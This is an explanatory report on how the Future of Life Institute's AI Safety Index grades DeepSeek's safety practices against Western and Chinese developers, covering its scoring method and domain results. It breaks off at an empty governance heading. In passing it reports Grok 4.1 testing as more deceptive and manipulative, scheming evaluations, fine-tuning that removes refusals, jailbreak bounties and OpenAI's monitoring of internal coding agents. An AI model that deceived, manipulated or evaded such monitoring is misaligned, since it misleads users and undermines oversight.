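# How outside scorecards rate DeepSeek's safety practices against Western AI developers

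## What is a safety-practice rating, and why is DeepSeek rated?

A safety-practice rating is a grade that an outside organisation gives an AI developer for what the developer does and publishes about the risks of its models. The main one is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. A panel of experts reads evidence on each company and grades it on the American school scale, from A to F. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has appeared in three editions, with an F in July 2025, a D in December 2025 and an F again in July 2026. No company does well. The highest overall grade in July 2026 was a C+, for Anthropic, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

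### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, China, and run by its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. It first raised outside money in June 2026. Liang himself supplied around 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in that round, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). One of Jiang's sources said Liang had told investors that DeepSeek cared only about making AI models more intelligent. Investors in a second round, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a single partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). They have no votes, as 郭 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). Outside shareholders therefore have little formal power to demand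 a safety policy, and the decision to write one rests largely with Liang.

DeepSeek is best known for its open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. When a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify it. This matters for safety because a developer can correct or withdraw a model on its own service but cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. People with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, until it stops refusing harmful requests.

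DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 matched o1, an OpenAI model of the same kind. The table shows DeepSeek's main releases since then, as listed in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2026), alongside the dates of the Index.

| Date | DeepSeek release | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
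| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528, a revision of R1 | |
| 24 June 2025 | | Evidence closes for the July 2025 edition |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, an experimental version | |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |
| December 2025 | | Second edition with DeepSeek appears |
| 24 April 2026 | V4, as a preview | |
| 3 June 2026 | | Evidence closes for the July 2026 edition |
| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro, in full release | |
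| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | |

V4.1-Flash-1017 was still the newest model on the list in late November 2026. DeepSeek offers its weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The July 2026 grades predate both this model and the full release of V4-Pro. DeepSeek (2026) said in its notice of V4.1-Flash that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4-Pro, then a month old, to the newer and cheaper model until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Customers of DeepSeek's service can therefore learn little from a safety test of V4-Pro about the model they now use, but any policies the company has can remain in place when its models change.

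### Practice and behaviour

Measured behaviour means a model's results on safety tests, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or how easily a tester can get round its refusals. These results can be better or worse than the developer's practice rating suggests. Suppose one developer publishes a detailed policy on biological weapons, invites outside testers and protects whistleblowers, but releases a model that gives dangerous instructions when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. Another developer publishes nothing, but its model refuses nearly every such request, however the user words it. The first developer gets the better practice rating, even though its model is easier to misuse.

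The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, the developer of the Qwen models, had no published safety framework but performed better on benchmarks than the reviewers had expected. DeepSeek had no published framework either, and the edition lists no progress for it. Two companies without published frameworks can evidently have models that perform differently on benchmarks.

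There is still a case for grading practice, because behaviour tests cover only a limited set of requests to an existing model. They cannot show what the company will do when its next model is much more capable, who has the authority to stop a release, or whether an employee can report a problem without being punished. Policies are relevant to all three questions, but they are easy to write. The Future of Life Institute itself concluded in July 2026 that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to actual safety practice.

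The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) mostly grades companies' practices, but it also grades outcomes. Five of its six domains cover what a company does, plans or discloses. The other, current harms, mainly covers outcomes, including scores on safety benchmarks from Stanford University and the results of automated jailbreaking, in which software searches for wordings that defeat a model's refusals. It also covers some practices, such as whether a company protects its users' data. An overall F therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a reader who wants to know how DeepSeek's models behave has to look at the test results separately.

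### What a rater looks for

Much of the evidence about safety practices comes from policies written in advance, tests of the model, and published accounts of the results.

The policy is a safety framework, in which a developer states which severe risks it tracks, at what thresholds it will act, and how. SaferAI, the research non-profit that analysed the frameworks for the July 2025 Index, divided the subject into four parts. In risk identification, the developer works out how someone might misuse its model, for example in a cyberattack, by studying the literature and having testers try. In risk analysis, it sets a measurable threshold for that risk, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help. Risk treatment is what the developer does when the model reaches the threshold, such as restricting access to the model or guarding its weights against theft. Risk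 governance covers who is responsible for the decision and who checks it independently.

A threshold is useful only if somebody measures whether a model has crossed it. Dangerous-capability evaluations do this by testing whether a model could help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Unlike a refusal test, which records what the model does when an ordinary user asks for something harmful, a capability evaluation is meant to find out what the model could do if nothing held it back. Testers therefore have to work to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a careless attempt will underestimate it. Some developers also test a version without the usual safeguards. This version is more informative for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards themselves.

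The most demanding design is the human uplift trial. Researchers give people a task related to a real harm, let some of them use the model, and compare how far the two groups get. The difference, called uplift, is how much the model helped. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic had run such a trial on biological risk. It also found that three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities of any kind. One reviewer complained that even these three rarely explained how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure. The reviewer had "very low confidence" that companies would detect dangerous capabilities in time. Companies earn credit in a practice rating for running tests, which doesn't mean the tests are good.

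A system card, also called a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. With a company's framework and system card, an outsider can see what threshold the company set in advance, how the model tested against it, and whether the company released the model or held it back accordingly. xAI had both a framework and evaluations by July 2026, but the reviewers objected that no procedure connected crossing a threshold to the release decision. DeepSeek publishes no framework, so outsiders have no stated threshold to compare any test results with.

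A launch notice is a poor substitute for a system card. DeepSeek's notice for V4.1-Flash-1017 has benchmark charts, prices, a web-based racing game the model built, and links to the weights, but no safety results. That omission proves little on its own, since a launch notice is an advertisement. A rater has to check whether DeepSeek has reported safety results elsewhere.

### Why outsiders do the grading

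Companies have largely chosen for themselves what to test and what to reveal. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute described an industry with "no common regulatory floor", in which a few companies adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic ones. It noted that China already had rules for advanced AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom had passed none for the most capable models. No single rule required developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco to report the same things in the same form. Outside scorecards try to provide a comparison between companies and put a little public pressure on those that lag behind.

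Another defect of voluntary policies is that companies can rewrite them. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger points. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute reports in the same edition that those four companies and xAI also published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union drew near. An outside reader who compares successive versions can notice both changes, but a customer who reads only the current policy would miss them.

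Outsiders cannot inspect work that a company keeps private. The institute's staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire to fill the gaps. Axios reported that five of the nine companies answered in 2026 and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not.

### Who the raters are

The Future of Life Institute describes itself as an independent non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies. It is also an advocate, and Axios noted that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share the concern. When the July 2026 grades came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". This outlook may help explain why grades are low across the board. It is a weaker explanation for the gaps between companies, because the same reviewers grade them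 all, but the institute's interests do shape what counts. One domain, existential safety, covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and a company that thinks such plans are premature will lose marks there.

Reviewers' backgrounds could affect how they grade a Chinese company. None of the six reviewers in July 2025 came from a Chinese institution. The seven in July 2026 included Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and DeepSeek still received an F. That result does not settle whether reviewers' backgrounds matter, because one reviewer in seven cannot change an average much and the institute that publishes the ratings keeps individual grades confidential.

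Mistral, the French developer that came last in July 2026, has a different complaint. It told Axios that the Index penalises open models, because the businesses that use them choose their own safety controls. DeepSeek could make the same complaint. It is a fair point about safeguards during use, since the developer of an open-weight model has less control over them. It is a much weaker objection to a low mark for a missing framework, because a company can still test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing the weights, and publish the results.

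SaferAI publishes its own ratings of how developers manage risk, focusing on safety frameworks. Its analysis also went into the July 2025 AI Safety Index, so agreement between the two on that subject is not independent confirmation. Researchers at Stanford University produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their models. This index is separate from the Stanford benchmarks of model behaviour that the AI Safety Index uses as evidence.

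### How DeepSeek came to be included

The Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index did not cover DeepSeek. The institute's July 2025 report dates that edition to December 2024, though the institute's website now lists it under November. It covered six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

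The institute added DeepSeek to the Index in July 2025. It chose companies by the performance of their leading models and wanted the list to represent developers worldwide. It cited DeepSeek's achievements in training models efficiently and its growing influence in Chinese AI. Safety work played no part in the selection, but the reviewers then applied the same criteria to DeepSeek as to companies that had been publishing safety policies for some time.

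## How does the AI Safety Index turn evidence into a grade?

The AI Safety Index uses documents to produce a numerical score. The Future of Life Institute followed almost the same procedure in July 2026 as in December 2025. The December edition is better for checking the arithmetic because its report gives the score behind every letter grade, while the July report gives only letters for the separate domains.

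### Choosing the companies and the indicators

To choose companies for the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started with the 11 April rankings on Arena, a website where users compare the answers of rival models. It also considered whether a company was still investing in the most capable systems, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta had stayed in the December 2025 edition for the same reason. DeepSeek released V4 thirteen days after those rankings, in time for the July evidence to cover it.

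Much of the evidence concerns a single flagship model that represents the company. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute used R1 for DeepSeek, although the company had already released the newer V3.1 and V3.2-Exp. A grade can also mix evidence about several versions of a company's model. In July 2026 the institute's evidence on xAI came from Grok 4.1 for dangerous-capability evaluations, Grok 4.2 for watermarking and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks.

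An indicator is a single item of evidence, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, human uplift trials, outside testing before release, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
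| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to the model, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

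The index has 37 indicators. The institute carried over 35 from the December edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use. SaferAI devised the four indicators for safety frameworks.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute issued in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Answering a survey is a form of information sharing, but endorsing a ban is a policy position, and a company could be very open about its risks and still oppose a ban. The endorsement indicator probably has little effect on the grade, since reviewers can give it as little weight as they like.

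### Collecting the evidence

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather most of the evidence through desk research. They read system cards, research papers, company policies, blog posts, interviews and testimony to governments, and add benchmark results. They prefer a company's own documents but also use news reports, because journalists sometimes uncover practices that companies have not disclosed. Specialist groups also contribute. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety work, supplied a list of published research, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped to assess whistleblowing policies.

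For the July 2026 survey, the institute emailed 35 questions to the companies on 20 April. Nearly half were about whistleblowing. The rest covered outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. DeepSeek answered neither this survey nor the one for December 2025.

Z.ai's results suggest that answering the survey can raise a company's score. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers nearly the same risk assessment evidence for Z.ai as for DeepSeek. Staff had found no dangerous-capability results, no human uplift trial and no bug bounty at either company. But Z.ai had said in its survey response that a Chinese government research academy had tested its models, and that outside testers could publish their findings without its approval. Z.ai scored 1.50 for risk assessment and DeepSeek 1.00. The institute reported that reviewers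 had recognised Z.ai for its outside testing, so the survey response probably accounts for most of the difference. Half a point in one domain adds about 0.08 to the overall score.

Answering the survey can also produce unfavourable evidence. In the July 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the Future of Life Institute reported an F for its risk assessment. DeepSeek didn't answer the survey and also got an F. Reviewers knew that Z.ai's model had not been tested by outsiders, but for DeepSeek they had only seen no sign of such testing.

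Staff put everything they find into tables called grading sheets, which reviewers read before they grade. Each domain has one sheet, with a column for each company. The sheet explains what each indicator covers and why it matters, and sometimes quotes relevant rules from the European Union or American states. The institute offers these rules as background and tells reviewers to use their own judgement.

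The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments and respond more to laws, official standards and drafts of future rules. For watermarking, which means marking a model's output so that people can recognise it as AI-generated, the July 2026 sheet gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a shared "Yes", based on a binding national standard that requires such labels. The sheet also reports that the government has acted against companies that break the rule, but it gives no separate evidence of what DeepSeek does. DeepSeek therefore gets credit for a legal duty on the assumption that it complies.

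### What the reviewers do

The Future of Life Institute picks reviewers for their expertise and checks for conflicts of interest. The seven reviewers in July 2026 included machine-learning professors, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and governance specialists, such as Robert Trager of Oxford. They received the grading sheets on 3 June, the cutoff date for evidence. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gave its eight reviewers ten days. The sheets had 280 entries, one for each of 35 indicators at each of eight companies, and some entries were a page long.

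Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise, giving every company a letter grade in each and adding a short explanation if they choose. The Future of Life Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might treat the lack of dangerous-capability evaluations as decisive and ignore bug bounties, while another counts all six risk assessment indicators equally. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which approach a reviewer took.

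To keep the grades consistent, the sheets describe what each letter means. Reviewers are supposed to apply these descriptions as fixed standards rather than grade companies relative to one another. The scale for risk assessment is paraphrased below.

| Letter | Number | The company's risk assessment | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | Comprehensive, using the best current methods, repeatable and independently reviewed | No potential for them |
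| B | 3.0 | Solid, with good efforts to draw out the model's abilities but limited outside review | Well controlled |
| C | 2.0 | Partial and of uneven quality, with little outside input | Mostly controlled |
| D | 1.0 | Piecemeal and weak, with no outside review | Poorly controlled |
| F | 0 | Nothing credible | Uncontrolled |

Reviewers can add a plus or a minus to a letter grade, which changes its numerical value by about a third of a point. An A- is worth 3.7 and a B+ is worth 3.3. The Future of Life Institute lists values only for the top few grades and the F, but the usual American scale gives 1.3 for a D+ and 0.7 for a D-. There is no grade between a D- and an F.

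Each letter grade combines a judgement of how much harm a model could do with a judgement of how well the company tests it. A company might run no tests on a model too weak to do serious harm, or test a dangerous model thoroughly. Neither case fits any row of the table, so the reviewer has to decide which column matters more. An A also requires that there be no potential for serious harm, so it is almost impossible for the developer of a very capable model to earn one, however good its tests are.

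DeepSeek's December 2025 grade for risk assessment shows how much discretion reviewers have. Every entry in DeepSeek's column of that sheet was "Not Mentioned". Under the grading scale, a company with no visible assessment should get an F, yet DeepSeek averaged 1.00, the value of a D. At least one reviewer must have given it a D or better. The published comments don't explain why, but that reviewer may have given some credit for Chinese regulation or been reluctant to treat silence as proof that DeepSeek had done nothing.

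### From letters to a score

The institute converts the letters to numbers and averages them for each domain. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute required grades from at least three reviewers before it would publish a domain score. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. DeepSeek's were 1.00 for risk assessment, 1.67 for current harms, 0.55 for safety frameworks, 0.00 for existential safety, 1.14 for governance and accountability, and 1.74 for information sharing:

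(1.00 + 1.67 + 0.55 + 0.00 + 1.14 + 1.74) ÷ 6 = 6.10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.02

The same sum reproduces the published scores of the other seven companies to within 0.01.

Finally, the institute converts the score back into a letter. It doesn't say how, but the published results suggest that a company earns a letter once its score reaches that letter's number. Under this rule, a D covers scores from 1.0 up to 1.3, a D- covers scores from 0.7 up to 1.0, and anything lower is an F. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Alibaba Cloud a D for its overall score of 0.98, but it received a D-. It would also have given DeepSeek a C- (1.7) for its current harms score of 1.67, but DeepSeek received a D+.

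This rule is a well-supported inference. It fits all 48 domain grades and all eight overall grades in the December 2025 report. It also fits the seven overall grades from July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, an F for a score of 0.62. The July 2026 report has one inconsistency, listing OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text beneath it. Under the rule, it should be a C.

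An F covers every score below 0.7, while a D or a D- spans only 0.3. In July 2026, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) all received an F, although xAI's score was nearly twice Mistral's.

### How much one reviewer matters

DeepSeek earned a D in December 2025 with a score only 0.02 above the boundary with a D-. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given DeepSeek a full letter less, say a D instead of a C, the domain average would have fallen by 0.20. Since the domain is one of six, the overall score would have fallen by 0.20 ÷ 6, or about 0.03. After rounding, DeepSeek's score would have dropped from 1.02 to 0.98, and its grade from a D to a D-.

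Five reviewers is an assumption, because the institute does not publish how many people graded each domain. It is plausible for governance and accountability, where all eight scores in December 2025 end in an even digit, as averages of five such grades must. With three reviewers, the minimum, the same change of mind would have moved the overall score by almost 0.06. If one of five reviewers had made a smaller change, from a D to a D-, the overall score would have dropped by 0.01 and DeepSeek would have kept its D.

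The letter grade is therefore a poor guide when a company is near a boundary, and a difference of a few hundredths between two companies means very little. Larger gaps are much more reliable. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the three leaders, scored 2.08 in December 2025, 1.06 more than DeepSeek. Even if every reviewer had raised DeepSeek by a full letter in every domain, it would still have finished slightly behind.

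### The limits the institute admits

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reliance on public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. This gap matters less for DeepSeek, which releases its weights publicly, but the general problem is serious for a company that publishes little and doesn't answer the institute's survey.

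The Future of Life Institute cannot check what companies say about themselves and assumes that their official reports are true. A developer can therefore gain credit by exaggerating its testing, while one that tests carefully but keeps the results private gets none. This is partly because the institute wants to put pressure on companies' reputations by making their safety practices visible and comparable, and only published practices can be compared in this way. That aim is reasonable, but the resulting grade is a better measure of a company's disclosures than of its actual safety practices.

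Another weakness the Future of Life Institute lists is that the Index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. The current harms domain relies heavily on benchmarks, and one reviewer in July 2026 called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that the domain probably understates harm, because effects on users' mental health or on education are hard to measure and compare between companies. It also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgement, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

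Grades also go out of date. In November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation of V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The Index looks for outside testing of this kind, but it had stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 grades more than five months before the assessment appeared, so the assessment could not count towards DeepSeek's F.

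### Equal weights and hidden disagreement

The institute gives all six domains the same weight but does not defend this choice, which affects the results. Safety frameworks has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, one indicator for safety frameworks would count for 1/24 of the overall score and one for information sharing 1/60. This difference may be justified, since a framework for handling severe risks is arguably more important than a signature on a voluntary code.

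DeepSeek's overall score for December 2025 changes if the domains are weighted differently. Counting safety frameworks double would give it 0.95, and counting existential safety double would give it 0.87, both a D-. Leaving out existential safety would raise the score to 1.22. Weighting each domain by its number of indicators would give DeepSeek 1.20 and move it ahead of Meta, at 1.08, but the top three companies would keep their places, with Google DeepMind third at 2.15. The order near the bottom of the table therefore depends partly on the weights, but DeepSeek stays well behind the leaders.

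The institute also doesn't publish how much reviewers disagree. DeepSeek's 1.00 for risk assessment could mean that every reviewer gave it a D, or that half gave it an F and half a C because they disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. There was some disagreement of this kind over governance in July 2026. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Publishing a range or standard deviation for each score would show how much reviewers differed without revealing who gave which grade.

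Every reviewer must have given DeepSeek an F for existential safety in December 2025, because its average was 0.00 and a single D- would have raised it above zero. Its 0.55 for safety frameworks was also published as an F, but at least one reviewer must have given it a higher grade.

The July 2026 results show less, because the report leaves out the domain scores. DeepSeek received a D- for current harms and for information sharing, and an F in the other four domains. Its overall score of 0.47 means the six domain scores added up to about 2.8. If the inferred rule for letters is right, the two D- scores total less than 2.0, so the four F scores total at least 0.8. No single F score can be that high, so in at least two of those four domains some reviewer must have given DeepSeek a better grade than an F.

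## How far is DeepSeek behind Western developers, and on what?

DeepSeek scored 0.47 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings, placing eighth of nine companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66, which put it 2.19 points, or more than two full letter grades, ahead of DeepSeek and only 1.34 points short of an A. The table gives the results for every company.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
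|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | **0.47** | **F** | **F** | **D-** | **F** | **F** | **F** | **D-** |
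| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

By letter grade, DeepSeek is furthest behind Anthropic on governance and safety frameworks. The two are closest on existential safety, mainly because Anthropic also scores poorly there. DeepSeek's grades match Mistral's in every domain except current harms.

### China against the West

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, and almost all of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77, about the same as the Chinese companies. Anthropic's lead over Mistral, 2.33 points, is larger than its lead over DeepSeek.

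The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one, because one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. Those three failures are weak evidence, since the Index covers five American companies (counting Google DeepMind as part of Google), three Chinese and one European. The spread of scores is more convincing, because the largest gap between adjacent companies is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese and Western companies are mixed together below Meta.

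Region could still matter, because no Chinese company scored above a D- and leaving out the three best Western companies is bound to make the West look worse. But Western developers' grades ranged from C+ to F, so "behind the West" describes DeepSeek's position poorly. DeepSeek is far behind the top three, well behind Meta, and close to xAI and Mistral. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, a leader in regulating AI safety.

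### Risk assessment

The evidence on DeepSeek's practices mostly concerns V4. Staff at the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations of V4 in any of the five areas they checked: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own goals) and manipulation of people. They also found no description of elicitation, a human uplift trial, outside testing before release or a bug bounty.

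OpenAI, which led this domain, reported tests of its GPT-5.5 model in four of the five areas, leaving out manipulation. The biology tests included 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. Another set drew on 52 laboratory protocols, and OpenAI compared the model's answers with those of 12 people with PhDs. In the cyberattack tests, the model tried to break into 15 simulated networks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires extra safeguards. It did not assign the higher "Critical" level, partly because the model could not build a complete working attack on well-defended real software by itself. Outsiders can check that reasoning against OpenAI's published thresholds, but DeepSeek has given them nothing comparable for V4.

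xAI did much less testing and received a D-. For Grok 4.1, it reported results on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on whether the model deceives or flatters its users. The cybersecurity results came from just two benchmarks, and there were none on automated AI research. One reviewer said the assessment had "gaping holes". The results also showed that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. xAI still finished above DeepSeek in this domain, so a company can get some credit for publishing a thin set of tests, even when the results are unflattering.

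Mistral did no better than DeepSeek. The institute's staff found nothing for its Mistral Large 3 model on any of the six risk assessment indicators, and Mistral also got an F. Z.ai had published a score on a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute noted that this was unrelated to risk assessment. A benchmark score measures an ability, and it counts as risk assessment only when it is used to judge whether that ability is dangerous.

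DeepSeek is no worse than the leaders on two of the six indicators. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, although Anthropic had run two on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. No company had commissioned outside experts to check its dangerous-capability evaluations, either.

One of these is outside testing before release. OpenAI's testers included the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. OpenAI said in its survey response that it had given outside testers up to three weeks of continuous access, including to a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. But OpenAI offers to pay its testers, which limits their independence, and the testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. xAI's system card did not specify any outside testing, and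 the institute found no public mention of any for DeepSeek's V4. Concordia AI's outside assessment of V4-Pro appeared only in November.

The bug bounties also differ in what they cover. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets round a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on all five of its biology questions. xAI's bounty covers ordinary security flaws, such as weaknesses in logins, and explicitly excludes the model's behaviour. DeepSeek had no public programme of either kind.

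A security failure at DeepSeek shows why a reporting channel matters. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users' conversations in plain text. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers emailed many addresses and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek never replied, but someone closed the database within about half an hour, so the company could evidently act quickly once it knew of the problem.

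### Safety frameworks

DeepSeek has no published safety framework. Along with Z.ai and Alibaba, it has signed commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign agree to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams, define baselines for risk and disclose their safety measures. The commitments cover many of the same subjects as a safety framework, but they contain no thresholds for DeepSeek's models and do not name anyone at the company who could stop a release. Companies got a little credit for signing, although one reviewer called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

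Anthropic has two frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. In the compliance framework, it defines large-scale harm as including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. It also sets two levels of dangerous capability for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control. Under the scaling policy, a named officer and the chief executive approve decisions about development and release. Anthropic also promises to publish risk reports every three to six months and to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its procedures.

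These details earned Anthropic a B-, the highest grade in the domain, despite serious complaints. Most of its thresholds are qualitative, and one reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had undermined frameworks across the industry.

xAI's framework is much weaker and received a D. Like Anthropic, xAI puts numbers on catastrophe, in its case more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also sets numerical limits for test results on biological and chemical weapons and on loss of control. But it does not identify who decides whether to release a model, and it provides for no audit. xAI also writes that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies, so a bad result need not stop a release. Even so, outsiders can criticise xAI for breaking or weakening its stated limits. DeepSeek has not stated any.

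Like DeepSeek, Mistral had not published a framework and got an F. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under which companies pledge to set thresholds for severe risks and explain what they will do if a model crosses them.

Z.ai and Alibaba had no frameworks and had signed the same Chinese commitments as DeepSeek, yet both received a D-. The institute attributes the difference to their dedicated safety teams. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff working on problems such as preventing jailbreaks. DeepSeek might have such a team, but it has not described one. Doing so would take very little effort, though a team that works on jailbreaks does not replace a policy on severe risks.

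### Existential safety

The Future of Life Institute found no public strategy from DeepSeek for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no plan for monitoring its models when its staff use them. xAI and Mistral had no monitoring plan either. xAI had earlier engaged with questions of strategy, but the institute found no sign of further progress.

The leaders' plans are also incomplete. The institute found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for keeping very advanced AI under control. None of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. The three leaders scored higher because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers.

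OpenAI also uses a separate AI model to review what its coding agents do inside the company, including their written reasoning, and to alert staff to actions that conflict with a user's intentions or company rules. Z.ai said in its survey response that it kept records of internal use for at least 30 days and checked them for abnormal activity. It still got an F for the domain, so DeepSeek would probably need to do more than describe similar safeguards to earn a higher letter grade.

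The difference is much bigger in the research counts. The institute counted publications from 2023 to May 2026 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, such as work on how models function internally or on supervising systems more capable than people. It left out system cards, studies of factual errors and research aimed at making models more capable.

| Company | Safety research publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
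|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Mistral | 0 each |

These numbers measure only quantity, and one important paper could be worth more than ten minor ones. They may also be less complete for some companies. The institute started from AI Lab Watch's existing list for the largest Western developers, but its own staff searched for publications by DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. The staff could have missed a few, but they are much less likely to have missed enough to bring DeepSeek near the leaders.

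DeepSeek does better on access for outside researchers. It releases its models' weights and some intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to study how a model's behaviour develops, and the institute described them as useful. Anthropic offers funding and mentoring through a four-month fellowship, and gives approved researchers credits, usually worth $1,000, to use its models. But it reserves deeper access for a small number of testing partners. DeepSeek gives anyone deeper access than Anthropic gives most safety researchers, though the institute found no sign that DeepSeek funds or mentors such researchers. xAI offered no funding, mentoring or deep access.

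### Governance and accountability

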